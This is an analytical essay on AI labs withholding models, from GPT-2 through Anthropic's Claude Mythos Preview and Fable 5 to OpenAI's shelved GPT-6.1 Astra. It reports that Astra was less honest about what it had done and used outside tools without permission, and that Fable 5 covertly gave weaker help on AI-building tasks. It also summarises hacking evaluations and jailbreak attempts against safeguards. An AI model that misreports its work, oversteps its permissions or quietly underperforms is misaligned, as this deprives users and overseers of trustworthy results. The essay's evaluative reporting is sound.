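OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse. Anthropic withheld its first Claude model in 2022 because, according to its chief executive, it feared starting a race. OpenAI announced its decision and its reasons, so people argued about it immediately. Anthropic's decision got most of its attention after Claude was on sale.

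### What OpenAI held back and why

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, over ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) warned that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam. The company therefore released a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

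OpenAI's announcement that it would withhold the full GPT-2 model was more tentative than its later reputation suggests. The company called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss how to publish risky research.

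OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, but it did not announce a schedule for releasing larger versions. According to MIT Technology Review, it adopted what it called "staged release" only in May, when it revised its February position. It released the full model in November.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
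| February | 124 million | 8% | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four institutions that studied GPT-2 in partnership with OpenAI. Some partners could use the larger versions before the public, so the partnerships were an early form of external evaluation.

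### Attempts to reproduce GPT-2

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of the same size and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He had assumed his model matched GPT-2 because he had used at least as much hardware and followed the paper closely.

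Leahy's model did not match GPT-2. His *Addendum* compares the two by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. On one standard test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model scored 109.47. He concluded that his model was probably less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2.

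Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 after OpenAI's August release. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. The students had no previous experience with language models, and the computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. They published their model for anyone to use.

The successful replication of GPT-2 was good evidence that OpenAI had reported the model's scores honestly, since the replicators had built their own dataset and got no reply when they asked OpenAI for details. It also weakened the case for withholding, because a malicious group with $50,000 could have done the same. OpenAI's own report on the release process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), accepted that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated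 people could replicate the results anyway.

### What OpenAI found about misuse

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues report that some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but few made explicit plans and most showed little technical understanding. They attributed the discussion to the media attention that followed the February announcement, so OpenAI's warnings may have helped cause it. The discussion had declined by mid-May.

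When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was possible. They trained versions of GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got them to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

The monitoring could not have detected misuse by a competent intelligence service, and several governments had experimented with GPT-2. It also took place before OpenAI released the full model, so it mostly provided evidence about the smaller ones. But the public had the 774-million-parameter version from August, and readers found its text almost as credible as the full model's. The lack of visible misuse that autumn was therefore some evidence that the full model would not cause a sudden flood of fake text either.

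### Publicity, or a test of a publishing norm

Many researchers thought OpenAI wanted attention. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics working on language had reacted mostly negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except media hype. Packt Hub collected similar posts from AI researchers. Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing reproduction. Mark Riedl called the decision "a win-win-win for OpenAI" because, he said, the company had done good work, made it look more impressive by withholding it, and got to talk about saving the world.

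OpenAI had reasons to want publicity, and it ended its announcement by inviting readers to apply for jobs. It had no language model on sale in 2019, so it lost no sales by withholding GPT-2. But the academics Howard mentioned were wrong that the model was nothing special, since ChatGPT came from the same line of models.

The defence of withholding GPT-2 was that somebody had to start practising caution before models became really dangerous. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released. By November, other organisations had released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 no longer protected anyone. OpenAI said it had finished the staged release anyway to give the field a complete test case.

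Some labs followed OpenAI's example with GPT-2. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted a staged release for their own text generator, GROVER, and Hugging Face held back some of its models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some experts still recommended staged release four years later. It also describes how staged release can fail. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the model, but somebody leaked the model 12 days later.

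OpenAI could have withheld GPT-2 both for publicity and out of sincere concern, and no document from 2019 shows how much each mattered. OpenAI did more than a publicity stunt required. It negotiated research agreements with outside institutions, published a template for others to use, and reported findings that made its original fears look exaggerated.

### What outsiders could tell about GPT-2

In February, outsiders could see GPT-2's test scores and hand-picked samples, and could try a small version of the model. The scores were impressive but mixed. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 got 63% right without training on the test's own data. The previous record was 59%, and people get over 95%. OpenAI admitted that GPT-2 was far behind the best systems at tasks such as translation and summarising.

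The samples were harder to judge. The most famous was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), complained that OpenAI had chosen both the best output and a prompt so absurd that nonsense would fit it. He pointed out that the model's unicorns had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang later added a correction because he had linked to the wrong set of unselected outputs. The right ones were much closer in quality to the hand-picked stories. OpenAI had estimated that about half of the outputs on familiar topics were reasonable.

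Each release then gave outsiders another point from which to extrapolate. The Cornell scores appeared too late to be used this way, but they show how accurate the extrapolation would have been. Going from 355 to 774 million parameters, slightly more than a doubling, raised the credibility score by 0.65 points. At the same rate, the full model would have scored about 7.3. It scored 6.91, so readers found it less of an advance than the smaller models suggested. Size had a larger effect on detection. A simple program could tell the smallest model's output from human writing 88% of the time, but the largest model's only 74% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

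The decision to withhold GPT-2 added almost nothing to this evidence about its capability. Salesforce released a large language model, CTRL, while OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2, so the two companies' choices reflected different policies at least as much as different models. Two students also rebuilt GPT-2, which showed that OpenAI's refusal to release it didn't mean it was years ahead. The most useful clue was OpenAI's statement in the announcement that it expected performance to keep rising with more computing and data, but this attracted much less attention. GPT-2 later became a common comparison for withheld models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

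### When Anthropic had Claude, and when it released it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on Nikhil Kamath's podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, as NDTV notes, so the company had a working model at least three months before customers did.

Amodei said Anthropic had worried about starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build AI systems safely. Once another company had released a chatbot, he thought the race had already started and Anthropic could join it. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes his estimate that "probably the world gained a few months" and reports his view that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay.

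This account makes Anthropic look both principled and early, and Amodei risked nothing by giving it in 2026. But researchers had described the delay in 2023, so he did not invent it for the podcast. The March 2023 release also makes it very likely that Anthropic had some working version months earlier. No outsider can now test how good that version was.

### The delay as a costly signal

The 2023 account came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Decoding Intentions*, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) asked how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. They distinguished four kinds of costly signal according to when the sender incurs the cost.

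| Mechanism | When the sender pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Building facilities for testing AI |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing to account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the cost | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

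"Decoding Intentions" classes Claude's delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up revenue for as long as it waited and could not recover it later. The paper describes the delay as an effort to avoid encouraging the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to cause, and to promote responsible norms in the industry. It rates the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks, as a less successful signal.

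The classification is reasonable, but part of the cost may have been reducible. A reputation for caution can help a company recruit staff and win customers, and Anthropic could gain that reputation from the delay even if it did not intend to.

A more serious problem is that the delay may not have met the sorting condition, which requires that a sincere company lose less by waiting than an insincere one. Any company that doubted a chatbot would sell would have expected to lose little by waiting, even if it cared little about safety. Amodei told Fortune that when Anthropic started, "we didn’t have any idea about how we would make money". Even OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to take off as it did.

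Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic in 2022 saw a 5% chance that a chatbot would earn 100 and a 95% chance that it would earn 1. The expected cost of waiting would have been 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1, or about 6. After ChatGPT's success, waiting looks as if it cost 100, but only the expected cost at the time is evidence of how much Anthropic cared about avoiding a race. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

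### Altman's objection

Helen Toner, one of the paper's three authors, sat on OpenAI's board. According to Futurism, Sam Altman said in an email seen by The New York Times that he had reprimanded her for the paper. He thought it endangered OpenAI while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis.

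In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Willison (2023) quotes the essayist Gwern, who argued that the paper was a pretext, since few people had read it and removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority on the board and the power to choose new directors. Others thought Altman was protecting OpenAI from a director's criticism. On either view, the reported objection concerned harm to OpenAI, not whether the paper was right about Claude.

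### Other reasons for waiting

Anthropic's first Claude may not have been ready for release. Amodei calls the 2022 model an early version, and a model that works for its developers can need months more work before the public can use it. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve many users.

The timing fits these explanations at least as well as it fits restraint. If fear of starting a race had been the only obstacle, Anthropic could have released Claude soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It took more than three months, which suggests that it still had to finish work on the model or find enough computing power. Restraint probably explains some of the wait before ChatGPT's release but little of the wait afterwards.

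The delay may also have done less to slow the race than Amodei believes. Some people in the AI safety community suspected that OpenAI's staff had heard about Claude and built ChatGPT partly in response. That was a guess, but a company that doesn't want to provoke its rivals has to keep its unreleased model secret.

### Whether Anthropic had promised to stay behind the frontier

Delaying the first Claude helped give Anthropic a reputation for letting other labs go first. In early 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, whose published scores beat those of rival models, and some people in the AI safety community accused the company of breaking a commitment not to push the frontier of AI capabilities.

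Nobody produced a written commitment of that kind. The critics cited private conversations and a company blog post in which Anthropic wrote that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and Gwern had each talked with Amodei and come away believing that Anthropic would not release a model ahead of the best ones available. Some employees reportedly had the same impression. Defenders replied that Anthropic had expressed a wish rather than made a promise, and that a company would struggle to raise billions of dollars if it pledged to sell inferior products.

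Both sides had a point. Several people who talked to the company separately are unlikely to have all misunderstood it in the same way. But tying hands works only if the commitment is public and clear enough for others to tell when the company has broken it. Anthropic may have gained trust from a commitment it never made in an enforceable form.

The dispute also raises the question of how long a signal of restraint stays informative. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this question for countries, using the same four mechanisms as the CSET paper to consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest point out that restraint shown while a country is weak may not predict what it will do once it is far stronger, since an aggressive country could behave well until it has the advantage.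 They add that a country's intentions can change, because its leaders change their minds or lose office. The paper therefore also considers "foreclosure guarantees", which would make the feared action very difficult or impossible.

In 2022 Anthropic had no chatbot business to lose and no rival product to compete with. By 2024 it had customers, investors and competitors, so its earlier restraint was a poor guide to whether it would hold back a model that was better than everyone else's. A lab could give a lasting assurance by letting an outside body veto its releases, which would restrain it even if its leaders or incentives changed.

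## Claude Mythos Preview: withheld, tested, then released with safeguards

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Outsiders learned far more about this model than about the first Claude. The British government tested it, and dozens of organisations used it. Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale 63 days after the announcement.

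### The announcement and its terms

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, writes that Fortune had revealed the model's existence in March after a data leak, before Anthropic announced it. Anthropic's staff had used an early version since 24 February, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the model's system card. The company therefore had six weeks' experience with the model before announcing it.

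The system card is 244 pages long. Anthropic had never before published one for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* in the newsletter The Batch. In the card, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, its best model on general sale. The score on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, rose from 53.4% to 77.8%, and the score on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad rose from 42.3% to 97.6%. Anthropic also said that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, and that it chose to do so because attackers could use the same skills as defenders.

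Anthropic gave access to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. Its *Project Glasswing* page names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar one. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It also pledged $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

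Officials reacted within days, and had to decide how seriously to take a model that almost nobody outside Anthropic had used. *That Mythos Moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes urgent discussions among the Bank of England, the Treasury and other British authorities, and reports that the US Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chairman summoned the heads of major banks.

### What outsiders could check in April

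Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could not check most of this. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical account, explained that over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. It acknowledged that this made some of its claims difficult to verify.

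As a partial remedy, Anthropic published hashes of some of the reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. Anthropic promised to publish each report once the disclosure process was over, at most 135 days after telling the software's maintainers. Anyone could then calculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic had already written the report in April. They still couldn't tell how many attempts failed or how much people helped.

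The count of "thousands" also depended largely on the model's own severity ratings. Contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic sent them the flaws it considered most severe, so the sample was not random, and the remaining reports may have been less reliable.

Outsiders could check a few findings immediately. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, looked for a flaw that Anthropic said had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. He found a fix dated 25 March, in the middle of code that was about 27 years old. Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected the caution to be warranted, partly because the maintainers of Linux and of curl,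 a widely used tool for transferring data, had recently begun receiving many good AI-written reports of flaws. Most of those reports presumably came from models that anyone could already use, so they support the concern about AI finding flaws but also suggest that this ability was not unique to Mythos.

Carlini and colleagues' most striking comparison concerned exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Building an exploit is a different skill from finding the flaw. Starting from Firefox flaws that Mozilla had since fixed, Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) says that this skill had worried Anthropic most in its internal testing. Much of the later argument about the model went wrong because people treated finding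 flaws and exploiting them as one ability.

### The British government's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models on the same tasks. It published its first results for Mythos Preview in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some of the tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level challenges 73% of the time. No model had completed any challenge at that level before April 2025.

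AISI found a larger advance on a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". The model has to take over a small company's network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The average number of steps completed is a better guide because it also counts progress in attempts that stopped short. But the steps are not equally hard, so completing 22 of the 32 may take much more or much less than 22/32 of the skill needed to complete them all.

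AISI concluded from this result that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The simulated network had no defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often have. AISI had also given the model access to the network at the start, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came first, so AISI learned little about its skill with the equipment.

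The test's token limit made the model look weaker than it was. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, while performance was still improving. At Glasswing prices, that many tokens would cost $2,500 to $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output, which is a small sum for a criminal gang or an intelligence service.

### A stronger version and a rival on general sale

In May AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

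| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Average steps, out of 32 | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | never | 16 | never |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 | never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not stated | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not stated | never |

The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence of improvement, since two equally good models would differ by three or more at least a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence, because no other model had completed it.

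The two versions caused a good deal of confusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early test results came from an internal version, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger one. The first published tests therefore understated the capabilities of the model the partners were using. The reverse happened with OpenAI's o3, where outsiders tested a better model than customers later got.

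GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had put on general sale, matched the first version of Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones". The two companies had made opposite decisions about models with similar results on the same test, so an outsider could not have ranked the models by which one was withheld. Sceptics emphasised that GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a wave of catastrophic attacks. However, OpenAI also restricted some hacking abilities to vetted users, and the version of Mythos Preview that partners had was better than GPT-5.5.

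AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies METR's time-horizon measure to security tasks, but requires an 80% chance of success instead of 50%. In February AISI had estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded that trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster one.

It also could not measure how far ahead they were, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

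### Attempts to match the findings with smaller models

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion," according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. He was responding to a post by AISLE, a security company that said much smaller models could do most of what Anthropic had shown.

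AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, had tested this on flaws from Anthropic's announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight small or cheap models the section of code that contained a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight spotted it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of the eight worked out the full problem in the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Fort concluded that the advantage in this field lies in the system that security experts build around a model, and that cheap models can do much of the work. He argued that "a thousand adequate detectives" searching everywhere would find more flaws than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look.

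A reader then gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. To his credit, Fort repeated the experiment on six models, three times each, and published the results. Every model flagged the faulty code every time, but only one recognised the repaired code as safe every time, and three never did. Those three raised an alarm whether or not the flaw was there, a likelihood ratio of about 1, so their success on the faulty code was almost no evidence that they could detect the flaw.

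False alarms matter when a model has to search a whole program. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one section of code in 100 contains a serious flaw and a model notices 95% of the flaws. If it also flags half of the sound sections, only about 2% of its alarms are real. If it flags 1% of the sound sections, about half are real. Running a thousand copies of the first model would overwhelm the software's maintainers with false alarms. Fort agrees that the surrounding system must catch these errors, but that takes either human time or a better model.

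Fort's models were also told where to look, and finding the right place was most of the original problem. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a writer with a background in security testing, describes how the security company Semgrep tried to repeat the search more fairly. Semgrep gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several open models the files that contained the two flaws and asked them to look for problems. None found either flaw, and they mostly failed even when the researchers named the exact section.

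Another company, Vidoc Security, got a different result. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that, of the two released models Vidoc tested on the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 reproduced it in three out of three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Semgrep and Vidoc ran Opus 4.6 with different software around it, which may explain why their results differ. If so, Fort is right that the surrounding system matters a great deal. But all these experiments began with flaws that Anthropic had already publicised, so they show that a cheaper model could sometimes have recognised the flaws, not that anyone would have found them with it.

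Fort has a business interest in the answer, since AISLE sells its own system for finding flaws. Bruce Schneier, the security expert who called Mythos marketing hype, relied mainly on AISLE's work and also advises the company. AISLE does have real results. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits it with finding six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl. Fort's later essay, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, compares AISLE's record with Anthropic's and cites a University of California, Berkeley, project that ranks AISLE first in three of eight categories. His comparison counts only public findings, which puts Anthropic at a disadvantage because most of its findings are still secret.

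Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, had the least obvious commercial stake of the model's critics. Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw in his code, and he called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Curl is a hard test because people and earlier AI tools had already searched it thoroughly. In April Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox, a much larger program, and credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of them.

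### How large the advance was

Anthropic's claim about exploits has held up well. Epoch AI built an index from about fifteen security tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits known flaws. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. An outsider following that trend would have expected such a model around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

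The gap was widest on the hardest tests. ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview reached the most serious level of attack on 16 to 18 of them, and GPT-5.5 on only one or two. Epoch took several of the scores in its index from the AI companies' own documents, but AISI's tests and ExploitBench support the same conclusion. LeCun's dismissal is hard to reconcile with these results.

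The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. Epoch counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations and found 142% more in April, and 262% more in May, than the 2025 level. The rise may reflect a much better model, but Glasswing also gave the organisations a great deal of free computing to search with. If they had used as much computing with Opus 4.6, they might have found many of the same flaws. Anthropic had already reported 112 flaws found by that model to Mozilla, and all were genuine.

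Glasswing members praised the model, though some had an interest in doing so. Amazon Web Services said it was better than earlier models, but Amazon also sells access to Claude. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said the model had not found entirely new types of flaw. The security company XBOW called the model a major advance but thought GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes because it cost much less to run.

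Epoch judged that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and could tell which flaws were serious. A model that can build an exploit can also use it to confirm that a flaw is real. That advantage is less dramatic than Anthropic's announcement suggested, but it saves time for the experts who have to read the reports, who had little to spare.

### The release of Fable 5

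Anthropic never put Mythos Preview itself on general sale. On 9 June it released a successor, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Glasswing partners received the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the security restrictions lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said partners would find Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

Separate AI systems, called classifiers, checked each request to Fable 5. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt to train a rival model on Claude's answers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is an average across customers, so Opus 4.8 could still have answered nearly all of a biologist's requests.

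Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That was 40% of the price of Mythos Preview and twice the price of Opus 4.8.

Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing the model because it had more confidence in its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Penn expected the safeguards to block some legitimate work at first. Before the launch, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets round a model's safeguards. None found one, but Anthropic disclosed that AISI had made progress towards one in brief testing.

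Customers could now check Anthropic's broader claims. The Batch reports in *Behold Mythos!* that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its general index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also led on several tests of programming and knowledge, but it ranked only 15th on a measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer.

Anthropic stated in the system card that Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker help with building advanced AI, but the model did not tell users when it did so. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, called this "shockingly hostile". A customer who tested Fable 5 on such work would have measured a weakened model without knowing it. In response to outside criticism, Anthropic quickly changed the policy so that Fable 5 either refused these requests or openly passed them to a weaker model.

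Three days after the launch, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national, including its own non-American staff, access to either model. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic saying that the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

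The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the controls ended on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026), Opus 4.8 would now also answer some routine requests about coding and debugging. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic adjusted the safeguards again when it released Fable 5.1 in September. The government, not Anthropic, was withholding Fable 5 for those two and a half weeks in June, so the model's absence was not evidence of what Anthropic thought about the risk.

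Even after general release, ordinary customers could not measure the hacking skill that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, because Fable 5 passed questions about hacking to a weaker model. They could confirm that Fable 5 was excellent at programming and office work. Outsiders still depended on AISI, the Glasswing partners and the few testers with special access for evidence about hacking.

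### Commercial reasons to restrict access

Restricting access was also good for business. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models*, published by The Economist on 16 April 2026, opens by observing that exclusivity is a powerful marketing tool. The board of an Asian bank had called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could join Glasswing. The article then gives three further ways a lab gains by keeping a model from the public, and each can be tested against events in June.

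The first is protection from distillation, in which rivals copy a model by training on its answers. They can't do this with a model they can't use. In February, Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs of distillation on an industrial scale. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that labs have lost tens of billions of dollars building models that others then distil and turn into commodities. One of Fable 5's classifiers looked for distillation, which confirms that Anthropic took the threat seriously. Anthropic gave a safety reason for this classifier too, saying that a copied model might come without safeguards.

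The Economist's second reason is a shortage of computing power. Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus 4.6, which suggests it was expensive to run, and Anthropic was already limiting how much customers could use Claude at busy times. According to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder, several people with knowledge of the matter said Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough capacity. Anthropic's plans for Fable 5 support this. The company included that model in ordinary subscriptions only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to pay extra until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it again.

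But a shortage of computing capacity doesn't fully explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. In June, when it was still short of capacity, Anthropic sold Fable 5 to anyone willing to pay for each use. It could have done the same with Mythos Preview in April and let the high price limit demand. Instead, it chose customers by who they were and what they would use the model for, as a company worried about misuse would.

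The third gain is power over customers. Many companies use programs such as Cursor, a coding tool that lets them switch between labs' models. Cursor's developers can't build on a withheld model, so customers may move to the lab's own tools. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* takes the idea further and describes a scenario in which labs keep their best models to build products nobody else can match, giving up most of their revenue from developers. Outside developers could build on Fable 5 from the day it was released, which is evidence against this being Anthropic's main motive.

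The timing also suited a company preparing to sell shares. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5. A model famous for being too dangerous to sell, followed by a version that anyone could buy, is an attractive story for investors. That doesn't mean the company planned it. A coming listing would also have been a reason not to withhold the model, because it would have made lost revenue more painful.

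The $100 million in credits was a weaker sign of sincerity than it looked. Anthropic valued the credits at its own list price, and the same usage would have cost $40 million at Fable 5's prices two months later. The computing probably cost Anthropic even less. The credits also introduced the model to some of the world's largest software buyers, who would pay full price once the credits ran out. Any lab launching an expensive new product might have made a similar offer.

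The best evidence that Anthropic was sincere about the danger is that its restrictions closely matched its stated fear. In April it said it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers. In June it released one with such safeguards and limited its hacking abilities to vetted users, although this annoyed paying customers. If Anthropic had invented the danger to hide a shortage of computing power, it would have had less reason to keep blocking hacking requests after the shortage eased, except to avoid admitting that it had exaggerated.

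Concern about misuse therefore explains well who got access, while a shortage of computing power may explain much of the timing. An outsider could have told the two explanations apart if Anthropic had gained plenty of computing power before its safeguards were ready, or if the safeguards had been ready first. But its safeguards improved and the cost of running the model apparently fell during the same two months.

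## Claims about stronger internal models in autumn 2026

Dozens of organisations used Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic withheld it from the public. By autumn 2026, people were arguing about models that almost nobody outside the labs had used. Their information came from OpenAI's explanation of a cancelled launch, anonymous employees, a document Anthropic filed with a financial regulator, and METR, which had seen Anthropic's internal data.

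### GPT-6.1 Astra and the alignment tests

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). She said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

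Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview because the model was very good at something dangerous, whereas OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was unreliable, and a model of almost any ability can lie about its work. Zeff also reported that Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. The trend baseline would predict such improvements in any new model, and the failed tests do little to confirm Zeff's report.

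The two may be weakly linked, since a model that can do more by itself has more chances to overstep. As an invented example, suppose a model fails such tests with probability 0.3 if it is a large leap and 0.2 if it is not. An outsider who gave the leap a 0.3 chance should raise that to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.14), or about 0.39, after learning that the model failed.

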